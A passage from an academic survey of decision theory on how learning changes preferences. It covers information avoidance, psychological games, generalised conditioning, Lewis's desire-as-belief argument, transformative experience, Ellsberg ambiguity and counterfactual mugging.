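Belief-dependent utilities can also make expectations self-fulfilling. Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse a person who loses utility whenever she gets less money than she expected. Suppose that each dollar of shortfall feels as bad as losing another two dollars, and that she can either take $60 or toss a coin for $200 or nothing. If she has been expecting the $60, taking it is worth 60 to her, while tossing the coin is worth only 40, because half the time she would end up $60 short of what she expected. But if she has been planning to toss the coin, she expects $100 on average. Taking the $60 would then leave her $40 short and be worth −20, while tossing the coin would be worth 0. So she prefers whichever option she had planned, even though she is better off planning to take the $60, which gives her 60 rather than 0.

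Kőszegi and the economist Matthew Rabin have argued that people can select the best plan among those they would actually carry out, which for her would seem to be taking the $60. But Kőszegi doubts that this is always possible. A person who has become pessimistic about life may lack the energy to exercise or study, and so confirm the pessimism. Such a person may not be able to simply switch to the optimistic expectations that would have provided the energy.

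### Avoiding information

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who conditionalises, does not cover agents whose utilities depend on their beliefs. Consider a man whose credence that he has inherited a serious disease is 0.5. Suppose his peace of mind over the next few years is worth 10 if he is sure he doesn't have it, 8 if he remains at 0.5, and 0 if he is sure he does. A free test would tell him for certain, so taking it would replace the 8 with an equal chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. If he has the disease, the test would also let him start a treatment worth 4, which adds 2 on average. The test has an expected utility of 7, so he declines it. If the treatment were worth 8, the total would be 9 and he would take the test.

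The theorem assumes that someone who ignores a piece of news is no worse off for having heard it. This man can ignore the result when he decides about treatment, but he can't keep feeling as he did when his credence was 0.5.

He avoids the test because at a credence of 0.5 he still has most of the peace of mind he would have if he were sure he was healthy, not simply because he cares about his beliefs. If his peace of mind at 0.5 were instead worth 5, halfway between the values at the two extremes, the test would not change it on average, because his average credence after the test is 0.5, the same as before. The test could then only help him.

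Other people prefer to know. Kőszegi imagines an employee who learns that she will get a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000. If she dislikes disappointments more than she enjoys pleasant surprises, she will want to find out the amount now, before she gets used to hoping for $20,000. But such a person may not want partial information. Suppose a job seeker is equally likely to have got a great job, a mediocre job or a terrible one. With Kőszegi's numbers, learning early which job she has got would raise her expected utility by 3, while learning only whether it is the mediocre one would lower it by 1. Two times out of three, she would find out that it isn't, and would have to wait to hear whether it is the great job or the terrible one.

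There is good evidence that some people avoid information. It is hard to show that they don't want it, rather than that they can't be bothered to get it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, therefore count only cases where a person knows that the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. In an experiment they describe, participants could be tested for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder virus, and 16 per cent did so for the one they considered more serious. This fits the idea that people fear the news, since the result for the more serious virus would be at least as useful to know.

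Evidence from medical settings is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Golman and colleagues report a survey of over 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18 per cent of those tested never returned for the result. Only 23 per cent of those who didn't return, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested, said they had been afraid to get the result. A study of 327 members of families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer included people who had declined genetic testing, but some of them may have had practical reasons.

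Declining didn't obviously protect these people's peace of mind. Among those who were very stressed about cancer at the start, the proportion of decliners with symptoms of depression rose from 26 to 47 per cent within a month. It fell among those who learned that they didn't carry a harmful mutation, and did not change among those who learned that they did. The participants chose whether to get the result, so the decliners may have been likely to develop these symptoms anyway. Still, Golman and colleagues think that people often misjudge how information will make them feel, and that knowing the worst is often less distressing than suspecting it. If so, some people who avoid a test are making a mistake by their own standards, and their choices are a poor guide to their utilities.

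The theories also don't fully fit the evidence. Someone whose utilities have the same general shape as those of the man in the example should avoid all useless information, yet participants in one experiment paid for information that could not affect their decision. Golman and colleagues also report a criticism by the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler that, in models of this kind, whether someone dislikes information doesn't depend on how likely they think bad news is. But women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing.

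### Guilt and other people's expectations

People also care about what others believe. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) founded psychological game theory, which studies interactions between people whose utilities depend on beliefs about what each of them will do, on beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. In this theory, only beliefs held before the game starts can affect utility. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended it to beliefs that players revise during the game.

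One of their examples is about guilt. Ann decides whether to trust Bob with some money. If she doesn't, she gets $1. If she does and Bob shares, they get $2 each. If he grabs the money, he gets $4 and she gets nothing. Bob feels guilty if he lets Ann down, and the more she expected from him, the worse he feels. Let β be his estimate of Ann's credence that he will share. Sharing is worth 2 to him and grabbing is worth 4 − 5β, so he prefers to share if β is above 0.4.

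Suppose Bob at first thinks Ann has a low opinion of him, and β is 0.2. Grabbing would then be worth 3, and he would prefer it. But then Ann trusts him. She can expect to gain from this only if her credence that he will share is at least 0.5. Bob realises this and raises β to at least 0.5, so grabbing is worth at most 1.5, and he shares. If Ann can follow this reasoning, she has good reason to trust him in the first place.

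Bob's preference has reversed because of what he learned about Ann's mind, although the money at stake is the same. This doesn't make him inconsistent. If someone had asked him beforehand what he would want to do if Ann trusted him, he could have reasoned the same way and said he would want to share. His preference for sharing comes from a fixed wish not to let people down, together with a belief about what Ann expects. To Bob, Ann's credence is a fact he doesn't know, like tomorrow's weather. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that one can replace Bob's estimate in the formula with Ann's actual credence, treat him as uncertain about it, and get the same behavior.

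### Writing beliefs into the outcomes

A defender of the standard view could try to treat every case the same way as Bob's, by making beliefs part of the outcomes. "Quitting after expecting to keep training" and "quitting after expecting to quit" would then be different outcomes, and the runner could value them differently without confusion.

This is a good reply to the charge that such people are irrational because they violate expected utility theory. The runner has a single utility function over the four outcomes in the table, and the man who declines the test maximises his expected utility. Both Caplin and Leahy's theory and Kőszegi's are set up this way.

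The beliefs have to be included explicitly, however, because adjusting the values of the physical outcomes isn't enough. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti showed this with an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote. A woman will send a man either flowers or chocolates, and she wants to surprise him. If he is sure she will send flowers, she prefers to send chocolates, and vice versa. The only equilibrium is for her to choose each with equal probability. If she valued only the gifts themselves, one would always be at least as good as the other, and she could send that one.

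Including beliefs in the outcomes may seem to make the theory flexible enough to explain anything, the same complaint made against explaining every change of taste by a hidden change of belief. Kőszegi partly answers this objection by proving that, under a mild further assumption, an agent behaves exactly like someone who cares only about physical outcomes if she meets three conditions: her expectations are never self-fulfilling in the way described above, she is consistent over time, and she neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake. Anyone who claims that anticipation affects her choices therefore has to find behavior that violates at least one of these conditions. But Kőszegi acknowledges that these three kinds of violation are broad categories.

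The rewriting does not remove the conflict between the runner's two selves. They agree on the value of all four outcomes but choose among different ones. In the fall, a plan to keep training, if she could rely on it, would bring enjoyment worth 4 and effort worth −1, for a gain of 3. By winter the enjoyment is settled, and keeping to the plan only lowers her utility by 1. The proof that the best plan is one the agent will want to carry out assumed that an act is worth the same whether or not the agent planned it. This is false for the runner, so fixed utilities and perfect Bayesian updating no longer guarantee dynamic consistency.

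Someone might reply that a real runner would be ashamed to quit after expecting to keep going, but this gives her a new desire instead of redescribing the ones she had. Suppose the shame makes quitting worse for her by 2. If she expected to keep to the plan, she now prefers keeping to it, by 3 to 2, and the conflict is gone. The shame also makes her expectations self-fulfilling, because if she expected to quit, she has nothing to be ashamed of and still prefers quitting, by 0 to −1.

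### Could an ideal agent value its beliefs?

Expected utility theory puts no limits on what an agent may care about. According to *Psychological game theory* (2022), an article from Bocconi University, all current work in the field assumes players are rational and treats emotions as part of their utility. These models don't capture how anger and anxiety can also disturb people's thinking. An ideal agent would presumably be free of that disturbance, but a person can feel guilty and still reason perfectly well.

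A mathematician may want to know whether a theorem is true even if she has no use for it. Her utility then depends on her beliefs, and it would be strange to call her irrational for that. Requiring an ideal agent to value only the state of the world and treat its beliefs as tools would therefore rule out too much.

A more serious worry is that agents who value their beliefs have a motive to believe things that are false. The runner in the table can get her highest utility, 4, only by being wrong about herself. Kőszegi admits that a person who gets utility from anticipation may prefer not to be rational, while someone who cares only about physical outcomes never does. People do seem to give in to this motive. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, participants changed their beliefs about their own ability more after good news than after bad news.

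But an ideal agent could recognise that a false belief would make it happier and still not hold the belief, because it would form its credences from the evidence. It might even want someone to deceive it, as people sometimes want a surprise party. That preference would be unusual but coherent. So there seems to be no good reason to deny that an ideal agent could have the runner's utilities.

Whether a rational agent would then be inconsistent depends on what else rationality requires. Personal equilibrium assumes that self 2 always does what is best from that point on, and under that assumption the runner quits. If she were resolute and knew it, she would expect to keep training, would do so, and would end up with 3 instead of 0. The case for resoluteness seems stronger here than it was for the saver, who by day 30 preferred the phone to the holiday she had planned. The runner's two selves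 have the same utility function, and both prefer the outcome in which she expects to train and does to the one in which she expects to quit and does, so if rationality forbids her to keep to the plan, she ends up worse off by both selves' standards.

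## The view that learning can change basic values

On the third view, news can change an agent's utility function. She may stop caring about something she wanted for its own sake, or start caring about something new. The marathon runner, by contrast, has the same utility function in the fall as in winter.

### A letter about a death

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), illustrate how learning can change basic values with an outgoing person who loses all interest in company when she learns from a letter that someone she loved has died. The woman with the lottery tickets could cite her wish to win as a reason for her new preference, but the letter gives the outgoing person no such reason for staying at home, since parties are as lively as they were before it arrived.

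A preference can be fundamental and still change through learning. Bradley doubts that anyone has a preference that no new information could change. Most people want to be rich, for example, but not if their riches would make others envious enough to kill them. Strohmaier and Messerli can accept this, because they claim only that some preferences rest on no others. They argue that a brain cannot store an endless chain of preferences and that a circular chain justifies nothing.

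A defender of fixed preferences might say that the woman has always preferred company when she is happy and solitude when she is grieving. She would then learn from the letter only which case she is in. This is the same strategy as dividing padded jackets into those people admire and those people laugh at. It is more plausible here, since many people know roughly how they would want to spend the weeks after a death.

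Whether she departs from her own plans depends on what she wanted for this case beforehand. If she told her sister a year earlier, "If anyone close to me dies, leave me alone for a while," she is now doing what she planned. If she instead said, "Drag me to choir practice, whatever I tell you," and now refuses to go, she is dynamically inconsistent. If she had never thought about it, she had no plan to break. So a fundamental preference can change with or without dynamic inconsistency.

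### A rule for changing desires

Bradley's third model, generalised conditioning, describes how the rest of an agent's preferences should adjust once some of them have changed. It uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which every claim has a desirability that measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. A claim's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each of them given the claim. A claim the agent is already certain of is no news, so its desirability is 0.

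Let p and v be the agent's credences and desirabilities before the change, and q and w the same things afterwards. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, whose credences or desirabilities the experience has directly changed. For credences, Bradley keeps the rule that the teacher used when she heard the forecast on a crackling radio. The new part is a similar rule for desirabilities. For any other claim X,

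w(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

For each possibility Aᵢ, the equation adds the change in Aᵢ's own desirability to the old desirability of X and Aᵢ together. It then averages these sums, weighted by the new credences.

Suppose that before the letter the woman thinks she is equally likely to spend Saturday with friends or alone. Company has a desirability of 6 and solitude −6. There may be a rail strike, which matters to her only because her credence that her friends will come is 0.8 if the trains run and 0.2 if they don't. The news that the trains are running would have a desirability of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−6) = 3.6. After the letter, company has a desirability of −2 and solitude 2, and her credences are the same as before. The equation gives

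w(trains run) = 0.8 × (6 − 2 − 6) + 0.2 × (−6 + 2 + 6) = −1.2.

She now hopes for a strike. Her derived preference about the trains has followed the change in her preference about company.

The rule is correct when the agent's preferences assuming each Aᵢ is true don't change. For example, if the woman preferred cards to charades assuming she had company on Saturday, she should still do so after the letter. If the letter changed that preference too, then "company" and "solitude" describe its effect too coarsely.

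Bradley's work also suggests a way to tell a change of taste from a change of belief. He argues that when only credences in the Aᵢ change, the differences in desirability between them should stay the same. If a different letter had raised the woman's credence in seeing her friends from 0.5 to 0.8, company would have been less of a surprise. Its desirability would have dropped from 6 to 2.4, and that of solitude from −6 to −9.6, leaving the difference at 12. The letter about the death took her from preferring company by 12 to preferring solitude by 4, so it changed more than her credences in the two.

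This test depends on choosing the right possibilities, and so does the rule. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, notes that for any two states of mind there is some set of possibilities on which generalised conditioning leads from one to the other. The rule therefore doesn't forbid any change outright. Grüne-Yanoff's main complaint is that it starts too late. Imagine a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying two of the restaurants again, he prefers Chinese to Afghan. He can't keep both of his other preferences without going round in a circle, but he could rank the three in any of these ways:

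- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Bradley's equations do not determine which of these rankings the diner should adopt, because they take the new desirabilities of all three cuisines as inputs. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the diner should change his preferences as little as possible. That rules out the last ranking, which reverses both of his other preferences when reversing one would be enough. Changing preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of reasoning that a person may have forgotten, and long-term plans require some stability. But the diner may have a reason to make the larger change if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have very similar menus, since whatever put him off one would probably put him off the other.

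Neither approach explains why the same letter would leave another person as sociable as ever. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that people are more committed to some preferences than to others, and that commitment is different from strength. A fickle lover has a strong preference that doesn't last, while someone's mild preference for $1,010 over $1,000 may last a lifetime. They imagine two medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly and who both see a patient die. If the experience has an intensity of 7, a student whose commitment to medicine is 6 will switch to physics and one whose commitment is 8 will not. This is a reasonable idea, but at present we can assign these numbers only by seeing who switched. Testing it would require measuring an experience's intensity without looking at whether it changed the person's preferences, which Strohmaier and Messerli admit would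 be difficult.

### When a reason stops motivating

Dietrich and List, who argued against reducing every change of taste to a change of belief, offer their own account of why tastes change. They have in mind cases like that of a man who gives up his racist preferences after befriending a neighbor of a different background. He may have learned that some of his beliefs about other people were false, but Dietrich and List think something more fundamental has changed too.

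In their model, every option has various properties, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. The agent also has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. Her preferences at any time come from applying this ranking to the properties of each option that motivate her then.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor, physics has a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. The student ranks a degree with both first, then one with only the professor, then one with only the mathematics, then one with neither.

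| What motivates her | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| The professor and the mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Only the professor | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Only the mathematics | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

She knows throughout which course has which property, so her preferences can change without any change in her beliefs. The model also fits the example of the letter. The bereaved woman still knows that parties are full of people, but this no longer motivates her to go. Learning something often draws attention to one property or away from another, so news can produce a change in preferences that it does not justify.

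However, the model allows less change than it seems to. If the student ranked every combination that included mathematics below having neither property, no shift in what motivated her could make her prefer physics to medicine. She could come to love mathematics only if the ranking itself changed, and the model treats the ranking as fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli add that this ranking looks very much like a preference. If it is one, then her preferences between courses are derived from it, and her most fundamental preferences haven't changed. Dietrich and List would then have a fixed-preference theory in which motivation can vary as well as belief. It would still depart from the standard view, because the agent's utilities for the outcomes would vary with what motivates her.

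### Are desires beliefs about what is good?

The letter changes a preference without giving a reason for the change. Learning might also change basic wants in a more rational way. If a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good, then evidence about what is good would change her desires, just as a forecast changes her confidence that it will rain.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that this cannot be right, first in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 2009) and then, with a simpler proof, in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 2009). Lewis was defending the view, which he attributed to Hume, that people act only to serve their desires. His opponent holds that believing something would be good can be enough to make a person desire it.

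Let T be the claim that a town will build a tram line, and G the claim that it would be good if the town built one. Lewis's four-step proof treats goodness as all or nothing and measures desirability from 0 to 1.

1. By assumption, a rational person's desire for the tram equals her credence that it would be good: v(T) = p(G). This has to remain true whatever she learns.
2. Learning that the town will build the tram does not change how desirable it is. This assumption is known as Invariance.
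3. Together these imply that p(G) = p(G | T), because her credence in G has to match a desire that learning T doesn't change. T and G must therefore be independent.
4. If she conditionalises, they cannot stay independent whatever she learns.

To see why the last step holds, suppose that T and G are independent and that her credence in each is 0.5. She then learns from a reliable source that at least one of them is true.

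| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town builds it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the tram would be good is now 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that the town builds it is still 1/2. If desire equals belief, she now wants the tram to degree 2/3 but would want it only to degree 1/2 if she learned that the town would build it, which violates Invariance. Lewis therefore rejected the equation between desire and belief.

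In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false in the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, a claim the agent is certain of has a desirability of 0, so a desirable claim becomes less desirable as the agent becomes more confident of it. Someone who is nearly sure that she will survive the day won't be thrilled to hear that she will, though she would be devastated to hear that she won't. Similarly, most people would pay to make a good thing happen, but not once it has already happened.

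Lewis defended Invariance by imagining a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in everlasting agony. He said that he would value this case highly, although he gave it almost no credence, because by stipulation pain is good in it. If a case is described fully enough to include what is good, a change in someone's opinions about goodness shouldn't change how much she values the case. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that Lewis also needs cases whose descriptions include a claim about their own goodness. His opponent needs only claims about whether ordinary facts, such as a new tram line, would be good.

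They still reject the simple equation, for a different reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and are both at risk of drowning. One can be almost certain, with a credence of, say, 0.95, that it would be good if Ann survived. It also seems about twice as desirable that both survive as that only Ann does. The equation would then require a credence of 1.9 that it would be good if both survived, but credences cannot exceed 1. Some philosophers have tried to save the equation by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. This avoids Lewis's proof, but the problem with Ann and Bob remains.

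The example shows that goodness has to come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness. In symbols,

v(A) = Σᵢ i × p(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i. The survival of both friends can now be twice as desirable as Ann's alone, even if one is certain that either would be good. Broome thinks that both sides of the debate about Hume can accept this, since they disagree only about whether people's desires are what ultimately makes things good.

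A further difficulty is that when someone learns A, the desirability of A drops to 0, but conditionalising on A leaves every p(Gᵢ | A) unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore conclude that the claims Gᵢ must change their content as the agent learns. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had similarly suggested, as a way round Lewis's proof, that "good" may be indexical. What it picks out may depend partly on the agent's state of mind, just as what "here" picks out depends on where the speaker is.

 

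These replies defeat Lewis's proof, but they do not show that learning changes anyone's basic values. The changes in desirability that Bradley and Stefánsson describe come from assigning desirability 0 to claims the agent is certain of, and her ranking of possible worlds can stay the same. Even someone whose moral opinions changed completely might have a single fixed preference for whatever is good and derive all her other preferences from it. Her basic values would change only if she cared about particular things, such as honesty or her friends' survival, for their own sake.

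### Values that a question brings into being

So far the agent has had one definite preference before the news and another after it. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how to work out what people value, argues, however, that many human values are underdefined, meaning that there is often no fact about what someone wants until a question or situation forces an answer.

A well-known survey experiment fits this idea. In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it, and whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. When the question about communist reporters came first, 36 per cent said that the United States should admit them. When it came second, 73 per cent did. About 90 per cent wanted Russia to admit American reporters if that question came first, and about 66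 per cent if it came second. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported these results in 1950 in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion*. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and again found a large effect, though a smaller one for the question about communist reporters.

The questions contained no news about reporters or about Russia. People who had just demanded access for their own side presumably felt they should grant the same to the other. They may have wanted to be fair all along, and the first question reminded them of it. In Dietrich and List's terms, equal treatment became a property that motivated them. On Armstrong's reading, many of them had no settled view to be reminded of. The experiment doesn't show which of these accounts is right, particularly because each person answered in only one order, so it compares groups and doesn't show anyone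 changing their mind.

Bradley's framework can accommodate Armstrong's reading. It represents someone with unsettled opinions by a set of credence and desirability functions, and she has a preference only where all of them agree. A question might lead her to discard some of these functions. She would then gain a preference without losing one, and she could not be dynamically inconsistent, because she had no earlier preference on the matter to contradict.

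### Choosing while expecting to change

People can often foresee that their values will change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers experiences that change a person's core preferences and also teach her what a kind of life is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Paul's main example is having a first child.

Someone deciding whether to have a child would normally estimate the utility of each outcome and weight it by her credence. According to Paul, she cannot do this, because the utility of being a parent depends largely on what it is like for her, and she can't imagine that beforehand. Surveys of parents are too coarse to tell her how she in particular would find it. Paul also thinks that an authentic choice has to come from imagining the life oneself, so relying on surveys would mean giving up authenticity, which is important. Paul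 suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become.

Strohmaier and Messerli find a tension in this, because if an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome, then a choice based on a wish to discover something unimaginable isn't authentic either. Other critics deny that the problem arises, because someone can learn from others that an experience is good without knowing what it is like, just as she can learn that a film is good without having seen it. Messerli and a co-author compared studies of how well people predict their future happiness, and found that people were wrong about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. If so, deciding whether to have a child is hard for the same reason as many other decisions.

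The unknown experience may also matter less to the choice than Paul assumes. In a model by Kevin Reuter and Messerli, a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood would be like. Her partner wants a child, and money counts equally for both options. Whatever parenthood would be like, having a child then scores at least 0.575 (0.4 + 0.175) and not having one scores at most 0.425 (0.175 + 0.25). Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would weight such factors and found that many could decide this way. Paul and two colleagues objected that people may give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

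Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. If 40 per cent of parents who were once like her give parenthood a utility of 2 and the other 60 per cent give it 4, she can use the average, 3.2. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that one parent's 4 and another's 2 may not be on the same scale, in which case averaging them makes no sense.

Someone who knows exactly how her preferences will change still has to decide which of them to follow. Isaacs says she should follow her present ones. This is simple, but it would allow a man who loves his work to save less for retirement just so that his older self can't afford to quit and go fishing. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences one would prefer to have. But that preference could change too, and it isn't clear why the present one should take priority.

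In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Anne, who used to dream of starting a family, now prefers to travel, and expects to prefer a settled life later.

| | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
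| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should travel. But suppose there are two equally likely future Annes, and the second gives settling down a utility of 5. The average utility of settling down then rises to 1.85, so she should settle down.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, through memories, shared values and the sacrifices past selves made. He thinks rationality alone puts few limits on the weights, so he also appeals to what would be reasonable, including moral considerations. Strohmaier and Messerli worry that this takes him beyond a theory of rational choice. They also point out that people often misremember how much they valued things, so Anne may not know her past utilities any better than her future ones.

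Pettigrew's method can also lead Anne to abandon her own plans if the weights shift so that her present self always has the most. Suppose that Anne will come to prefer a settled life as she gets older, whatever she decides now. In ten years the older Anne will be the present self, with a weight of 0.6. If today's Anne then has 0.3 and the youngest 0.1, settling down will score 1.7 and travelling 1.3. Anne will abandon a plan to keep travelling, although she foresaw everything that happened and used the same method both times. She could prevent this by keeping each self's weight fixed as she ages, but then the self who is choosing would not always have the most weight.

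## The view that a rational agent may depart from its plans

The people in the earlier examples abandoned their plans because they were impatient, because a feeling they cared about was already in the past, or because their values had changed. On the fourth view, an agent with none of these reasons can still depart from its plan without being irrational. Its values are fixed, it reasons carefully, and it only learns something it knew it might learn. The two best examples are a bet on colored balls and an encounter with someone who can predict what people will do.

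### Betting on an urn

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor doesn't know. She will draw one ball and win $30 if it has a color she bet on. Daniel Ellsberg, who published the example in 1961, compared four bets.

| Bet | Number of winning balls | Expected winnings in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $10 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 |
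| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $10 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $20 |

Suppose she judges each bet by its worst case. She then prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people share these preferences. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. No single set of credences can explain both choices. Someone who prefers red to black presumably thinks red is more likely, but someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" presumably thinks black is more likely. The bettor instead considers a whole set C of possible credences, one for each mixture of balls, and gives a bet f the value

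V(f) = min Σₛ p(s) × u(f(s)), taking the minimum over every p in C.

Governments might show the same caution when choosing policies. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat each p in C as an expert's opinion. When the experts disagree, a government might follow the precautionary principle and choose the policy that does best according to its most pessimistic expert. Their example is about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. As in the urn example, the experts know that one outcome, a weak response, has probability 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 divides between a medium and a strong response.

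Now suppose someone will tell the bettor whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". If it is yellow, she wins either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. Before the draw, she prefers the plan of choosing black, because this amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which is worth $20.

Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. She conditionalises every p in C on this news. If all 60 of the other balls are black, the probability of red is now 30/90, or 1/3. If none of them are, red is certain. Red's worst-case probability is therefore 1/3, which makes it worth $10. Black's worst-case probability is 0, which makes it worth nothing, so she now prefers red, contrary to her plan.

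She has a reason to change her mind. A bet on "black or yellow" was safe because every black ball missing from the urn meant an extra yellow one. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she loses that protection, and a bet on black depends on how many black balls there are, which she doesn't know.

She can also foresee this. If she hears the news, she will end up with "red or yellow", which is worth $10 to her now. If she doesn't hear it, she will bet on "black or yellow", which is worth $20. She would therefore pay almost $10 not to hear a free and accurate report about the ball she is betting on. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents with a single credence in each claim.

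### Why the two properties conflict

The problem arises even without the worst-case rule, for anyone who has the two preferences that Ellsberg described and will hear whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If yellow wins nothing, she plans to choose red over black. If yellow wins $30, she plans to choose black over red. Dynamic consistency requires her to want to carry out each plan when she hears "not yellow". But by then the amount that yellow would have won cannot affect the outcome. She faces the same choice in both cases, so consequentialism requires her to have the same preference in both. She therefore cannot meet both requirements.

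Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, states the general result that preferences sensitive to ambiguity must fail one of the two properties. Galanis also splits dynamic consistency into two halves and proves that one half is equivalent to always valuing information. That half requires an agent to prefer f to g now if it would prefer f to g after learning A and the two plans have the same outcomes when A doesn't happen. An agent that violates this requirement will therefore sometimes prefer not to know something, and this isn't limited to cases involving urns.

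Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

Partial compromises are possible, because the conflict depends on what the agent will learn. The bettor would face no conflict if she were going to learn only whether the ball was red. Red has a known probability, so this news does not separate the two colors whose unknown probabilities offset each other. In general, a worst-case agent is consistent if C is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of one member's credences about which news will arrive with other members' credences given that news.

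Bastianello and colleagues propose adding the missing combinations to C. In the urn case, one new member takes the probability of "not yellow" from the case where all 60 non-red balls are yellow (1/3), and the probability of red given "not yellow" from the case where all 60 are black (also 1/3). This member gives red a probability of 1/9, although the bettor knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. Another new member makes red certain, so "black or yellow" is worth nothing in the worst case. She would therefore rather bet on red, with 30 winning balls, than on "black or yellow", with 60. Bastianello and colleagues accept this preference as a reaction to the extra ambiguity that the news will create. Adding the combinations makes her consistent, but it seems to replace one mistake with a worse one.

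### Counterfactual mugging

The bettor gets into trouble because she has no definite credence in black. The person in the second example has definite credences and updates them perfectly.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a completely honest being called Omega that can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells a man that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks him for $100. His answer will have no other consequences, and he will never meet Omega again.

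Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails would have been worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a plan to refuse would have been worth nothing. After the toss, his credence in tails is 1, and paying loses $100. If he had known about the deal in advance, he could have signed a contract to pay someone a $1,000 penalty if he refused. But he hears about it too late to make the plan he would have made, and he departs from that hypothetical plan when he refuses.

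The proof that the teacher's best plan included her change of mind does not apply here. It depended on her planned act for one forecast having no effect on what happened after the other, whereas what the man would do on tails determines what he gets on heads. The formal condition for dynamic consistency doesn't apply either, because it compares only plans with the same outcomes if the event in question doesn't happen. But he does disagree, in the ordinary sense, with the plan he would have preferred.

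One reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar version. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are not home, so a neighbor buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Most people would probably feel they owed him the money. Another reader replied that people repay a neighbor partly because they will want more favors from him, and nobody has that reason to pay Omega.

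Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov had posted the problem, recommends paying. A policy π assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. The theory tells the agent to find the policy that maximises

Σₛ p(s) × u(π, s),

where p is its credences before it observed anything and u(π, s) is the utility of following π in state s. The agent then does whatever that policy assigns to its actual observation. It never replaces p(s) with p(s | E) when it evaluates policies. This doesn't stop it from responding to news. In the teacher's case, the best policy is still to carry the umbrella only after a bad forecast. But in Nesov's case, the best policy is to pay on tails. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

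A symmetrical version of the problem makes a better case for paying. In this version, Omega asks the man for $100 however the coin lands, then gives him $10,000 if he would have paid had it landed the other way. Once he has seen the coin, paying can't affect whether he gets the $10,000. Yet people who always pay gain $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while people who always refuse get nothing.

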